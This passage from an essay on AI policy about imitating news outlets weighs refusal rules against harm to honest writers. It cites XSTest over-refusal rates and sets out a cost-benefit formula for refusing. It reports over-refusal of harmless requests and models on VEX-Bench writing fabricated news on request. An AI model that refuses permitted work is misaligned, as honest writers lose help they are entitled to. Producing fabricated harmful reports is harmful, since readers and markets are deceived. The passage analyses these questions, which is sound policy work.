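| Bank failure | Declines, but could write it in ordinary news register | Leaves out Reuters, but could write the rest | Declines | Writes it, and the company may close the account later |

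A good rule would allow the first four requests and prevent the false bank report. Refusing all imitation would block the first four, and it wouldn't reliably prevent the false report because the user can ask again without naming Reuters. Judging the content is the only approach in the table that works for all five requests.

That result makes it look better than it is, because the descriptions contain facts that a model wouldn't have. The model would probably write the press release even if the water main had not burst. The teacher might be a propagandist, although a story about an invented town would be of limited use to one. Few people would believe the goose story, in which a statue lays an egg, even if someone removed the satire notice.

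The class exercise and the newspaper's draft raise a separate issue, which is whether someone presents AI-written text as their own. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". The teacher's request breaks neither rule, but a student who handed in the same text as her own reporting would break both, regardless of its style.

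The rules also work better together than alone. A model could write in any outlet's style, leave out the outlet's name unless the attribution is accurate or the piece is obviously a joke, and decline to write a false story that could do serious harm. The company could monitor accounts for patterns that don't show up in a single request. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI already allow roughly this combination, although VEX-Bench found that several companies' models still write fabricated stories on request.

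### The cost of refusing honest writers

When a model wrongly refuses to write in an outlet's style, the harm is easy to overlook because nothing gets published. A press officer may lose half an hour. A small newspaper without a copy editor, or a reporter writing in a second language, may lose help that a larger newsroom could get from its own staff.

Anthropic used to prohibit all kinds of campaign and lobbying content. In its August 2025 *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said the ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, and replaced it with rules aimed at deception and disruption. A ban on imitating named outlets could easily be too broad in the same way, because it would also restrict writing that honest people do every day.

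Models can also refuse a harmless request because of how it is worded. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process. One version of Llama 2 completely refused 38% of them. Models have changed a lot since then and the test was not about news, so this figure is not an estimate of how often models refuse style requests today.

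A simple calculation can help to compare the two kinds of mistake. Refusing a certain type of request does more good than harm if

p × H × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the share of these requests that come from deceivers, and H is the average harm when a deceiver gets the text. d is the share of refused deceivers who get an equally good text elsewhere, and C is the average loss to an honest writer who is refused.

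Suppose 1% of requests for a local news story in agency style come from deceivers, and 90% of those deceivers, if refused, would succeed with another model. Refusing such requests is then worthwhile only if one deception does more than 990 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal, since 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 990. A false story about a water main might occasionally do that much harm, but most would not.

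For the bank report, half of the requests might come from deceivers. If 90% of those deceivers would again go elsewhere after a refusal, the report would need to do only 10 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify refusing. A bank run would do many times more harm than that, and the honest half could use an invented bank.

These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to replace them. Even the companies would find p hard to measure, because they rarely learn whether a story was false. The calculation still shows that the right answer depends much more on the story's content than on its style.

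Leaving out a false Reuters credit has almost no effect on honest writers, who don't need it, or on deceivers, who can add it themselves. The main benefit is keeping users from publishing an imitation without noticing the agency's name in the dateline.

### When another model is available

The value of d is probably high for organised propagandists. A refusal by ChatGPT or Claude would hardly slow the Dougan network, for example, because it already runs its own altered models.

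For other people, d may be much lower. Someone who wants to frighten a neighbour or make a quick profit from a falling share price may not know how to run a model at home, and may give up after a refusal. Other commercial chatbots are easier to use than a home-run model, but they differed greatly in how often they complied on VEX-Bench. A company's refusals therefore prevent more harm when its competitors refuse the same requests.

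*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the document, rejects the idea that capable open models make a company's rules irrelevant. This seems right for severe and sudden harms, where stopping even a tenth of the attempts is worth a lot. The argument is less convincing for ordinary news writing, where a refusal inconveniences many honest users and the few deceivers can use another model.

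Refusals can drive deceivers away from the services where investigators might catch them. If ChatGPT had declined to edit the first "Bogus Bylines" article, the operators might have moved to a private server, and OpenAI would have had no records connecting the articles. But the operators did get many articles published before OpenAI exposed them.
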